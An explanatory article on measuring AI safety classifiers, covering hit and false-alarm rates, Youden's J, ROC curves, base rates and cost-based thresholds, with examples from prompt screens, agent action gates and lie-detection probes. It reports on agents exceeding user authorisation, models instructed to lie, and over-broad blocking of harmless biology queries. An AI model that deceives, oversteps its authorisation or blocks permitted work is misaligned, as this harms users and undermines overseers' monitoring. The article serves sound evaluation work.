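# Reporting hits and false alarms together in AI safety classifiers

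## What hit rates and false-alarm rates measure

A safety classifier, or detector, labels a prompt, an answer, an action or a whole transcript as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models use detectors to catch misuse by people and misbehaviour by the models. Detectors can miss harmful cases and flag harmless ones. A detector that flags more readily will usually catch more harm but also stop more harmless work. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

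### Where detectors work, and what follows a flag

The most familiar use is screening prompts. Anthropic described one such screen in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Smaller AI systems run alongside Claude Fable 5, and when one of them detects a request in a protected area of biology, Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological capabilities, answers instead. The screen deliberately covers clearly harmful requests, "dual-use" requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. At the model's launch in June 2026, the classifier blocked almost every biology query. An update in August cut biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic did not report a hit rate with that figure. It wrote only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research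 content, so readers cannot tell whether the update reduced detection, or by how much.

Detectors also screen the actions an AI agent proposes. Under manual approval, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier instead reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and decides whether a command may run. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 commercial models in a similar gate. The model scores each action against a list of rules, such as one covering the permanent deletion of data, and ordinary software uses the scores to decide whether to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

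Some detectors look for deception by the model itself. In the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the detector receives a question and a model's reply and decides whether the reply is a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the experimenters had instructed the model to deceive and it answered wrongly on a statement that it otherwise gets right. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares four lie detectors. One is a second language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning, and two are probes, which are small classifiers that use the numerical activity inside the tested model.

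The consequences of a flag vary widely. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers block any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning but send higher-risk cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. They read files and web results as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a blocked agent in auto mode usually looks for a safer route, and that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged conversations in context and may dismiss the flag or ban the account. The company notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and users can appeal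 against a ban. A false alarm is therefore a false accusation against a person or AI system, and it may lead to a single retry or, if the reviewer also errs, the loss of an account.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A case is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Flagging a harmful case is a hit, or true positive, and not flagging one is a miss, or false negative. Flagging a harmless case is a false alarm, or false positive, and not flagging one is a true negative. Whether a case counts as harmful depends on its label, which a person or another model has usually assigned from written rules.

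The hit rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the proportion of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Machine-learning papers often call it recall, and medical papers often call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the proportion of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

TPR = hits / (hits + misses)

FPR = false alarms / (false alarms + true negatives)

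In a hypothetical example, a company tests two detectors, A and B, on the same 1,200 conversations, 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, flagged (hits) | 170 | 184 |
| Harmful, let through (misses) | 30 | 16 |
| Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless, let through (true negatives) | 980 | 940 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 6% |

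B catches 14 more of the harmful conversations than A but wrongly flags 40 more of the harmless ones. Neither detector dominates the other, because neither is at least as good on both rates and better on one. Readers would pick B if they saw only the hit rates and A if they saw only the false-alarm rates. To choose between the detectors, the company needs to know how common harmful conversations are, how serious each kind of mistake is, and whether gaps of this size could be due to chance.

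A perfect score on either rate alone is easy to get. A detector that flags every conversation catches all 200 harmful ones, for a hit rate of 100%, but it also flags all 1,000 harmless ones. A detector that flags nothing has a false-alarm rate of 0% but catches no harmful conversations. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is still 83%, because it is right about 1,000 of the 1,200 conversations. A detector that flags 30% of conversations at random will have, on average, a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, will average zero.

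Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 200 of 1,200 (16.7%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which is 170 of 190 for A (89.5%) and 184 of 244 for B (75.4%). Precision matters most to a reviewer looking at a flagged conversation, but it depends partly on how many harmful cases the test's designers include. The test set in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) had 5,761 harmful prompts and only 600 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier from Meta, flagged 4,241 of the harmful prompts and 29 of the harmless ones, giving a hit rate of 73.6%, a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a precision of 99.3%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 94%, and precision falls much further where harm is rare.

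### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors give each case a score that rises with the apparent likelihood of harm, and flag the case if the score reaches a threshold. Beno fixed the threshold at 0.5 before running the tests. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so both rates rise or stay the same, and raising it has the opposite effect. The hit rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold form the detector's operating point, which is 85% and 2% for A and 92% and 6% for B. Based on these figures alone, A and B could be the same system at two thresholds.

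A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random flagging lies on the diagonal between them, and a perfect detector reaches the top left corner. Researchers often report only the area under the curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 0.5 for a detector that performs at chance and 1 for one that separates the cases perfectly.

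The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because it includes thresholds that nobody would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. But at a threshold that gave 2% false alarms, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1% it caught only 18.9%, so a company that could tolerate no more than 1% would miss about four deceptive runs in five.

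Anthropic published two operating points for auto mode. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flags. With both stages running, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Adding the second stage therefore removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms but lowers the hit rate from 93.4% to 83%. Because Anthropic reported both rates, readers can judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

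A mistake in setting the threshold makes the whole operating point wrong. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a hit rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1% for their deception probe. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the hit rate was 73.2%.

### How far chance could move a rate

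Every measured rate is an estimate from a limited sample. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed so that about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test would produce a range containing the true rate. Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval of 79.4% to 89.3% for A's hit rate and 87.4% to 95.0% for B's. The false-alarm rates come from five times as many conversations and have narrower intervals, 1.3% to 3.1% for A and 4.7% to 7.6% for B.

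Harmful cases are usually scarcer than harmless ones. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real commands, but its 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, or about nine misses. The same method gives an interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Beno's cases were not, since they came in families of 18 to 32 that shared one software-development scenario, so the paper's intervals come from resampling whole families instead of single cases.

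### The unit and the harmless cases

A false-alarm rate depends on the unit being counted and can change greatly with it. In Beno, a model named Jev 1.14, given one-sentence rules, wrongly matched a rule in 2.49% of the instances where the rule did not apply. But the gate checked each action against 23 rules, and a single wrong match was enough to interrupt the user. At the same threshold, 77 of the 252 actions that broke no rule (30.6%) drew at least one wrong match. If the errors had been independent, 23 chances at 2.49% would have produced a rate of about 44%, so the errors presumably clustered on the same actions.

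False alarms also add up over a session. At 0.4% per action, a session in which the classifier checks 100 harmless actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, again if errors were independent. Companies often publish the share of sessions with any flag instead. Anthropic reported that its customer Gusto saw a denial in about 10% of sessions, but that figure includes correct denials. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the share of sessions that triggered the safeguards below 5%. If nearly all sessions are harmless, this sets a rough ceiling on the false-alarm rate per session. But it is an average over all users, and most requests related to biology and chemistry went to the weaker model at that time, so a biologist's experience would have been very different.

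The hit rate and false-alarm rate at one operating point may have different units. In *AgentDecept*, hit rates are measured per agent run, while false-alarm rates are measured per neutral turn. A harmless run with many turns has many chances for a false alarm, so the probe could flag well over 2% of harmless runs.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers used. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports tests of HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts, on seven harmless datasets. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged none of the school mathematics problems and 5.3% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The average over the seven sets was 1.2%, which doesn't show how much the rate varied between them.

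Most ordinary traffic is obviously harmless, so test builders often add difficult harmless cases. Beno's include a dry run, a file moved to the trash, and a deletion that is only quoted in a note. Suppose that A's 1,000 harmless conversations had included 900 everyday ones and 100 questions from toxicologists, and that A had flagged 9 of the everyday conversations (1%) and 11 of the toxicologists' questions (11%). The overall false-alarm rate would still be 2%. If half the conversations had come from toxicologists, the same detector would have had a false-alarm rate of 6%.

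Not every "harmless" dataset is free of harmful content. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false-alarm rates of 0.04% and 0.01% for a detector's verdicts on model answers, averaged over five datasets of mathematics, programming and general questions. The report treats these as apparent rates because nobody has fully audited the datasets and a few of the queries or answers may be unsafe. If the detector correctly flagged just one unsafe answer in every 10,000, that would account for the entire 0.01% rate.

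### Three senses of "paired"

In this field, "paired" can refer to the two rates of one detector at one threshold, such as A's 85% and 2%. It can also refer to a comparison of two detectors on the same cases, which uses the cases where their verdicts differ. A and B can be compared this way because both judged the same 1,200 conversations, but the totals in the table do not show which conversations only one of them flagged.

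The remaining sense concerns how people build the test. Matched versions are a harmful case and a harmless one that differ only in what makes the first harmful. Cooney and colleagues built much of their test this way, using each trivia question once with instructions that encourage honesty and once with instructions that encourage a lie. Reacting to a question's topic doesn't help a detector on such a test, because both versions have the same topic.

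## What the difference between the two rates tells

Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

J = TPR − FPR

Detector A has a J of 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83, and detector B has a J of 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86. Medical writers usually give the formula as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, as Weisstein does in *Youden's J Statistic*. The result is the same because specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect detector has a J of 1. A detector that flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate has a J of 0, whether it flags 1% of each or 99%. J is negative, with a minimum of −1, if a detector flags harmless cases at a higher rate than harmful ones. Reversing all of that detector's verdicts would make its J positive.

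On an ROC plot, J is the height of the operating point above the diagonal. At A's false-alarm rate of 2%, the diagonal is at 2% and A's hit rate is 85%, so the gap is 83 points. B's gap is 3 points larger. Whether chance could explain that difference depends on how often the two detectors disagreed about the same conversations.

### From tornado forecasts to diagnostic tests

The formula is 66 years older than Youden's paper. In July 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts for districts of the central and eastern United States, of which 96.6% were right. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions. Finley forecast 28 of them and missed 23, and he also forecast 72 that did not occur. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts G. K. Gilbert's reply, published two months later, that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would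 have been right 98.2% of the time.

That November the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a different score in a short paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined a forecaster who takes a share i of the forecasts from an infallible method and makes the rest at random, and he used i as the measure of success. If the random forecasts predict a tornado with probability r, then

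TPR = i + (1 − i)r

FPR = (1 − i)r

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that i is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. For Finley it is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. A's results match those of a detector that knows the answer for 83% of conversations and flags about 12% of the others at random. For B, the figures are 86% and about 43%. Real detectors don't work like this, but in the model random flagging raises both rates equally, so it adds nothing to J.

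Other people later proposed the same score, or nearly the same one, under new names. Murphy mentions Kuipers, who in 1954 in the Netherlands proposed a version that estimated chance from historical weather records, and Flueck, who in 1987 acknowledged in a footnote that his measure was identical to Peirce's. Youden proposed a version for medicine in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950), as an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two of them really differ in how well they separate the sick from the healthy. Meteorologists now call the measure the Peirce skill score, the Kuipers skill score or the true skill statistic. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper from Meta by Collot, Fraser and colleagues, also lists "informedness", "bookmaker informedness", "ΔP" and "net detection rate".

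Meteorologists still disagree about which score suits rare events. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's skill score is the only one in the literature adequate for forecasts of events such as avalanches and tornadoes. They require, among other things, that a score separate skill from lucky guesses, which the percentage of correct forecasts does not do.

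Finley's figures also show a limitation of J. His false-alarm rate was only 2.6%, so his J was close to his hit rate of 54.9%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that J tends towards the hit rate when events are rare, because correct "no" forecasts dominate the table. Safety classifiers often have false-alarm rates this low or lower. If A's false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 1%, it would raise half as many false alarms, but its J would rise by only 0.01, the same as if it caught two more of the 200 harmful conversations.

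### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the specificity. It has the same information as J on a scale where guessing scores 0.5:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = (J + 1) / 2

Balanced accuracy is a linear function of the difference between the two rates, so both measures always rank detectors in the same order. A's balanced accuracy is 91.5% and B's is 93%. Ordinary accuracy reverses the order, at 95.8% for A and 93.7% for B, because the test set had five harmless conversations for every harmful one, which gave the false-alarm rate five times the weight of the miss rate. If the test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations and both rates stayed the same, ordinary accuracy would equal balanced accuracy and B would score higher.

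### How a detector distorts a measured rate

J matters most when a company uses a detector to measure how often something happens. Developers run a new model on thousands of prompts and have another model, usually called a judge, label each answer. They then report the share of answers the judge flagged. The judge is the detector here, and its errors change the reported share in a predictable way.

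Suppose that a share x of the answers is truly harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − x. The total share that it flags, y, is therefore

y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + J·x

The table shows the shares that A and B would flag on average if they judged three models.

| Truly harmful answers | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
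| 5% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 14.6% |

A model that never gives a harmful answer has a measured rate of 2% under A and 6% under B. The real rates of the last two models differ by 5 points, but the measured difference is 4.15 points under A and 4.3 under B. Collot and colleagues base their argument on the fact that a judge multiplies every real difference between two models by J. A judge with a J of 0.5 halves the differences, and a judge with a J of 0 gives every model the same measured rate.

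Classifier errors distort ratios more than differences, and J doesn't measure that distortion. The last model gives harmful answers twice as often as the one above it. Under A it appears to do so about 1.7 times as often and under B about 1.4 times, although B has the higher J. B's false alarms add 6 points at the bottom of the scale, so if a new model halved harmful answers, the reduction would look much smaller with B as the judge.

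### Correcting the measured rate

If the judge's two rates are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true share:

x = (y − FPR) / J

When A flags 10.3% of answers, the estimate is (10.3 − 2) / 0.83, or 10%. Dividing by J also enlarges every error in the flagged share, y. An error of 1 point becomes 1.2 points in the corrected share if J is 0.83, 5 points if J is 0.2 and 20 points if J is 0.05. The formula fails when J is 0, because the flagged share then no longer depends on the true share.

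Errors in the two rates matter too. If the estimated hit rate is 1 point too high, the corrected share comes out too low by about x/J points. If the estimated false-alarm rate is 1 point too high, the corrected share comes out too low by about (1 − x)/J points. When harm is rare, x is small, so nearly all the error comes from the false-alarm rate. For example, if A flags 3% of a model's answers and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the corrected share is 1.2%. But the 95% interval for A's false-alarm rate runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. At 1.3% the corrected share would be 2.0%, and at 3.1% it would be slightly below zero, which in practice means no sign of harm. A thousand harmless test conversations are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

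The correction also works only if the judge has the same two rates for every model. Collot and colleagues warn that it may not, because judges can favour their own answers or those of related models. If A's false-alarm rate were 2% on one model's answers and 4% on another's, the two models would appear to differ by almost 2 points even if they were equally safe. A's developers could not detect this from J if they had calculated J from both models' answers together.

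### Carrying the uncertainty into a test

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a formal test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit α. The tester has a small set of human-labelled answers and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above α, and certifies the model only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption.

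The human-labelled answers first provide estimates of the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate. These convert the limit into the share that the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit:

α′ = FPR + J·α

The judge then labels the large set. The flagged share must be below α′ by a margin that allows for three sources of chance error: the sampling of the large set, the estimate of the hit rate and the estimate of the false-alarm rate. With n judge-labelled answers, h harmful and b harmless human-labelled answers, and a 5% risk of certifying a model that should fail, the cut-off is

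α′ − 1.645·√[α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/h + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/b]

Suppose a company wants to certify that fewer than 5% of a model's answers are harmful. It runs A on 10,000 answers, with A's rates estimated from the 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations. The 5% limit converts to a flagged share of 6.15%. If the company treated A's rates as exact, it could certify the model with a flagged share below about 5.8%. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates lowers the cut-off to 5.3%, which corresponds to a true share of about 4%. About 70% of the variance under the square root comes from the false-alarm rate. The company could reduce that part by labelling more harmless conversations by hand, but not by running A on more answers.

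Feng and colleagues also work out when the judge is worth using at all. The alternative is to ignore the judge and test the model on the human labels alone. For large samples, and for a true failure rate x, using the judge gives the better chance of certifying a safe model only if

J² > [α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/x + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − x)] / [x(1 − x)]

With a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.34 for A, well below its squared J of 0.69. With a limit of 5% and a true rate of 3%, the right-hand side rises to 0.99, which is above A's squared J, so the human labels alone would do better. B misses by more in this second case, with a right-hand side of 2.01 and a squared J of 0.74. A J above 0.8 may therefore not be enough when failures are rare, and B is the worse choice here even though its J is higher.

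The experiments used simulated data, two collections of toxic or hateful comments, and answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to prompts from the SafeRLHF safety dataset. The test kept wrongful certifications near the intended 5%, and with a good judge it certified more safe models than a test using human labels alone. An idealised version given the judge's exact rates always did better, and Feng and colleagues call the difference the "Oracle gap". Prediction-powered inference, a rival method that combines human and judge labels without modelling the two rates, also usually did better. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their method shows the tester what is wrong with a judge.

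The paper's claim of guaranteed error control is somewhat too strong, because its theorem limits the risk to 5% plus a term that shrinks as the labelled sets grow. The method also uses a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues say may be less precise when human labels are extremely few or failures are rare. Safety testers often face both problems. The error rate also rises if testers use the same human-labelled answers to choose the best of several judges and to run the test, so Feng and colleagues call for a separate set for choosing the judge.

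### The case for choosing judges by balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues ask which single score a company should use to choose a judge. They want a score that does not change with the share of harmful cases in the labelled set, that stays the same if "safe" rather than "harmful" is the positive label, and that accounts for errors on both harmful and safe cases.

Accuracy fails because a judge can score well by always choosing the more common label. Precision depends on prevalence and becomes a different quantity when the labels are swapped. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2·hits / (2·hits + false alarms + misses), so it leaves out true negatives. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the harmful and harmless classes, so it doesn't depend on which class is called positive, but it still varies with prevalence. Collot and colleagues also reject measures such as Cohen's kappa,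 which correct for chance agreement between two labellers, because the aim is to match the truth, not another labeller. The area under the ROC curve meets their requirements but needs a score for each case, and many judges give only a verdict.

Detectors A and B illustrate the complaint about F1. On the 1,200 conversations, A has the higher F1, 0.87 to B's 0.83. If the set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations and each detector kept the same error rates, B would have the higher F1, 0.93 to A's 0.91.

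The paper then gives two cases from Meta's own work, each with two judges and 1,000 labelled samples. In each pair, the table lists the judge that flags more readily as the looser judge.

| | Case 1, looser | Case 1, stricter | Case 2, looser | Case 2, stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful or non-compliant samples | 83 | 83 | 200 | 200 |
| Hits | 63 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
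| Hit rate | 76% | 57% | 25% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% | 83% | 84% |

In case 1, accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 are all higher for the stricter judge, while balanced accuracy is higher for the looser one (0.81 against 0.75). In case 2, accuracy is again higher for the stricter judge and balanced accuracy for the looser one (0.61 against 0.60). Collot and colleagues treat the looser judge as the right choice in both cases. But the cases show only that the scores disagree. They don't test that choice, because neither compares models whose true rates are known.

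The evidence for the choice comes from a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges, with hit rates and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. Each judge ranked the models by the share of answers it flagged, and the best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Separately, each score was used to pick a judge using a simulated labelled set.

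| Score used to pick the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when Collot and colleagues varied how rare violations were in the labelled set. Accuracy's loss was more than twice as large on sets with fewer than 5% violations as on balanced sets. Larger labelled sets helped every score, but the benefit mostly levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

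The paper's main text gives 800 labelled samples and 200 answers per model, but its appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. The main text also understates the extra ranking error from using accuracy or F1. It puts the increase at roughly 30–50%, but the losses in the table imply about twice the error for accuracy and almost three times for F1.

### Where the argument is weaker

The simulation is a poor guide to choosing between good judges because its judges are random. When both rates can be anything from 0 to 1, half of all judges have a higher false-alarm rate than hit rate, so they tend to rank the models backwards. In one scenario in eight, all three judges are like this, and only 2% of judges have a J of 0.8 or more. A score can therefore do well in the simulation largely by avoiding terrible judges, which accuracy is bad at. If 5% of cases are harmful, a judge that catches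 5% of them and flags 10% of harmless cases is right 86% of the time, while one with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% is right only 71%. But a company choosing between A and B has already ruled out judges like the first.

For good judges, sampling noise matters more. Collot and colleagues are right that J determines how much of a real difference survives on average. The number of answers needed to detect that difference, however, also depends on how much the flagged share varies from sample to sample. For models with similar true rates, that number is proportional to

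y(1 − y) / J²

False alarms raise y, and as long as y is below one half, a higher y means more noise. Take two models with true rates of 5% and 10%, and 1,000 answers from each. Classifier A reduces the 5-point difference to 4.15 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the measured difference is 3.4 standard errors. Classifier B leaves a slightly larger difference, 4.3 points, but its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the difference is only 2.9 standard errors. B would need about a third more answers to give equally strong evidence. If about half of the answers were harmful, B would be slightly better than A.

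This changes the conclusion about Meta's two cases. For models with violation rates near the 8.3% of case 1, the two judges would need almost exactly the same number of answers, even though their J values differ by 0.12. In case 2, for models near the 20% rate of the labelled set, the looser judge would need about a third more answers than the stricter one. So the judge with the higher J is probably worse for the paper's intended purpose.

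The gap in case 2 is also too small to rely on. The two J values differ by 2.5 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 4 points if the judges had been tested on separate sets of this size. They were tested on the same set, so the true standard error may be smaller, but the published totals don't show which samples they disagreed on. Collot and colleagues give no interval for the difference.

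Murphy describes a score from 1885, by the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, that takes the noise into account. It equals the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If the labelled set has the same prevalence as the models being compared, the judge with the highest score needs the fewest answers. Unlike J, Doolittle's score depends on prevalence. It has to, because the best judge for comparing two models depends on how common the behaviour is in them, though Collot and colleagues count a score's dependence on prevalence as a fault. J remains a reasonable choice when the prevalence is unknown or varies widely between models.

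### Measuring a population and acting on a person

A judge's errors can partly cancel out in a count of harmful answers. If it misses ten harmful answers and wrongly flags ten harmless ones, the total is still right. If the total is wrong, a tester who knows the two rates can correct it. The errors of a detector that blocks requests or suspends accounts can't be offset or corrected this way. Subtracting the expected false alarms from the total doesn't restore a wrongly suspended account, and a missed attack is no less harmful because the detector also blocked a harmless request.

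J can also be the same for detectors with opposite faults. One with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40% has a J of 0.5, and so does one with a hit rate of 50% and no false alarms. On the 1,200 conversations, the first would catch 180 of the 200 harmful ones and wrongly flag 400 harmless ones, while the second would catch 100 and wrongly flag none. A company might use the first to decide which conversations get a more careful automatic check, and the second to block requests without review. Swapping them would be a serious mistake, and comparing their J values would not reveal it. The first is also worse for counting, since it would need almost seven times as many answers as the second to tell a true rate of 5% from one of 10%.

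Anthropic's auto mode shows the problem in a deployed system. The first stage alone has a hit rate of 93.4% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, which gives a J of 0.849. With both stages the rates are 83% and 0.4%, and J falls to 0.826. By this measure the second stage made the system slightly worse, although it removed nearly all of the false alarms. Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on how much damage they do. Choosing by J assumes an answer to that question, because J implies a cost ratio between the two kinds of error that depends on prevalence, as Smits (2010) explains in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*.

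Collot and colleagues accept much of this. They advise readers to check the full table of outcomes and the error rates for each class alongside balanced accuracy, and they note that some safety teams may care most about catching violations. They want a single number because two judges can each be better on one rate, as A and B are, which leaves the comparison undecided. Their J values of 0.83 and 0.86 produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on treating one point of hit rate as equal to one point of false-alarm rate. Readers can calculate J from the two rates but can't recover the rates from J.

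## Choosing a threshold when harm is rare and errors cost different amounts

In the test of detectors A and B, one conversation in six was harmful. The share is usually far smaller among ordinary users. Suppose a company runs both detectors on one million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and each detector has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as in the test.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
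| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful conversations caught | 850 | 920 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 150 | 80 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 19,980 | 59,940 |
| Precision | 4.1% | 1.5% |

On the test set, A's precision was 89.5% and B's was 75.4%. Precision is now much lower because there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, compared with five in the test set. B catches 70 more harmful conversations than A but raises 39,960 more false alarms, or about 571 for each extra catch, compared with fewer than three on the test set.

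People often judge a detector by its error rates alone and overlook how rare the harm is, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes how this affects systems that watch a computer network for break-ins, using an imagined small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

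Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system, and A's figures support this. Catching all 1,000 harmful conversations would raise A's precision only from 4.1% to 4.8%, while halving its false-alarm rate would raise it to 7.8%. For half of its flags to be right, A would need a false-alarm rate of 0.085%.

A company rarely knows the prevalence exactly, but it can report precision for several plausible values. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, does this for prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%. Its figures are deliberately cautious because they combine the lower confidence limit of the hit rate with the upper limit of the false-alarm rate. The same method gives A a precision of 2.5% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

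### The expected cost of an operating point

Whether 571 false accusations are too many for one extra catch depends on how bad each error is. Let π be the prevalence, C_miss the cost of missing a harmful case and C_alarm the cost of flagging a harmless one. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected cost per case is

π(1 − TPR)·C_miss + (1 − π)·FPR·C_alarm

Lowering the threshold slightly raises the hit rate by ΔTPR and the false-alarm rate by ΔFPR. The extra hits save π·ΔTPR·C_miss, and the extra false alarms add (1 − π)·ΔFPR·C_alarm. The change is worth making if the saving is larger, that is, if

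ΔTPR / ΔFPR > (1 − π)·C_alarm / (π·C_miss)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve is steep near the bottom left and flattens towards the top right, so the best threshold is where the slope has fallen to the value on the right-hand side. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an example with five harmless cases for every harmful one. If both errors cost the same, the best threshold is strict, at a slope of 5. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is much looser, at a slope of 1/5.

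The slope equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is how many times as common that score is among harmful cases as among harmless ones (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, 2026). Combining the likelihood ratio at a case's score with the prevalence gives the probability that the case is harmful. The detector should flag the case if that probability is above C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

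Moving from A's operating point to B's raises the hit rate by 7 points and the false-alarm rate by 4, a slope of 1.75. B is therefore better only if a miss is more than 999/1.75, or about 571, times as bad as a false accusation. The company could also flag nothing or flag everything, and the same calculation shows when each option is best.

| One miss is as bad as | Cheapest option |
| --- | --- |
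| Fewer than 23.5 false accusations | Flag nothing |
| 23.5 to 571 | Detector A |
| 571 to about 11,700 | Detector B |
| More than about 11,700 | Flag every conversation |

The best argument for stating costs explicitly is that every threshold already implies how many false accusations are as bad as one miss. A company that writes this ratio down lets other people dispute it, and can work out a new threshold when the prevalence changes. Provost and Fawcett's method addresses the usual objection, that nobody knows the costs, by looking for the detectors that are best under some range of costs. They agree that people seldom know the costs precisely. The table does the same for A and B. A company that considers one miss as bad as somewhere between 50 and 400 false accusations can choose A without settling on a number.

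When harm is rare, knowing which error is more important to avoid isn't enough to choose a threshold, though Smits argues that it is. Almost everyone would agree that a miss is worse than a false accusation, but the answer in the table depends on whether it is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse.

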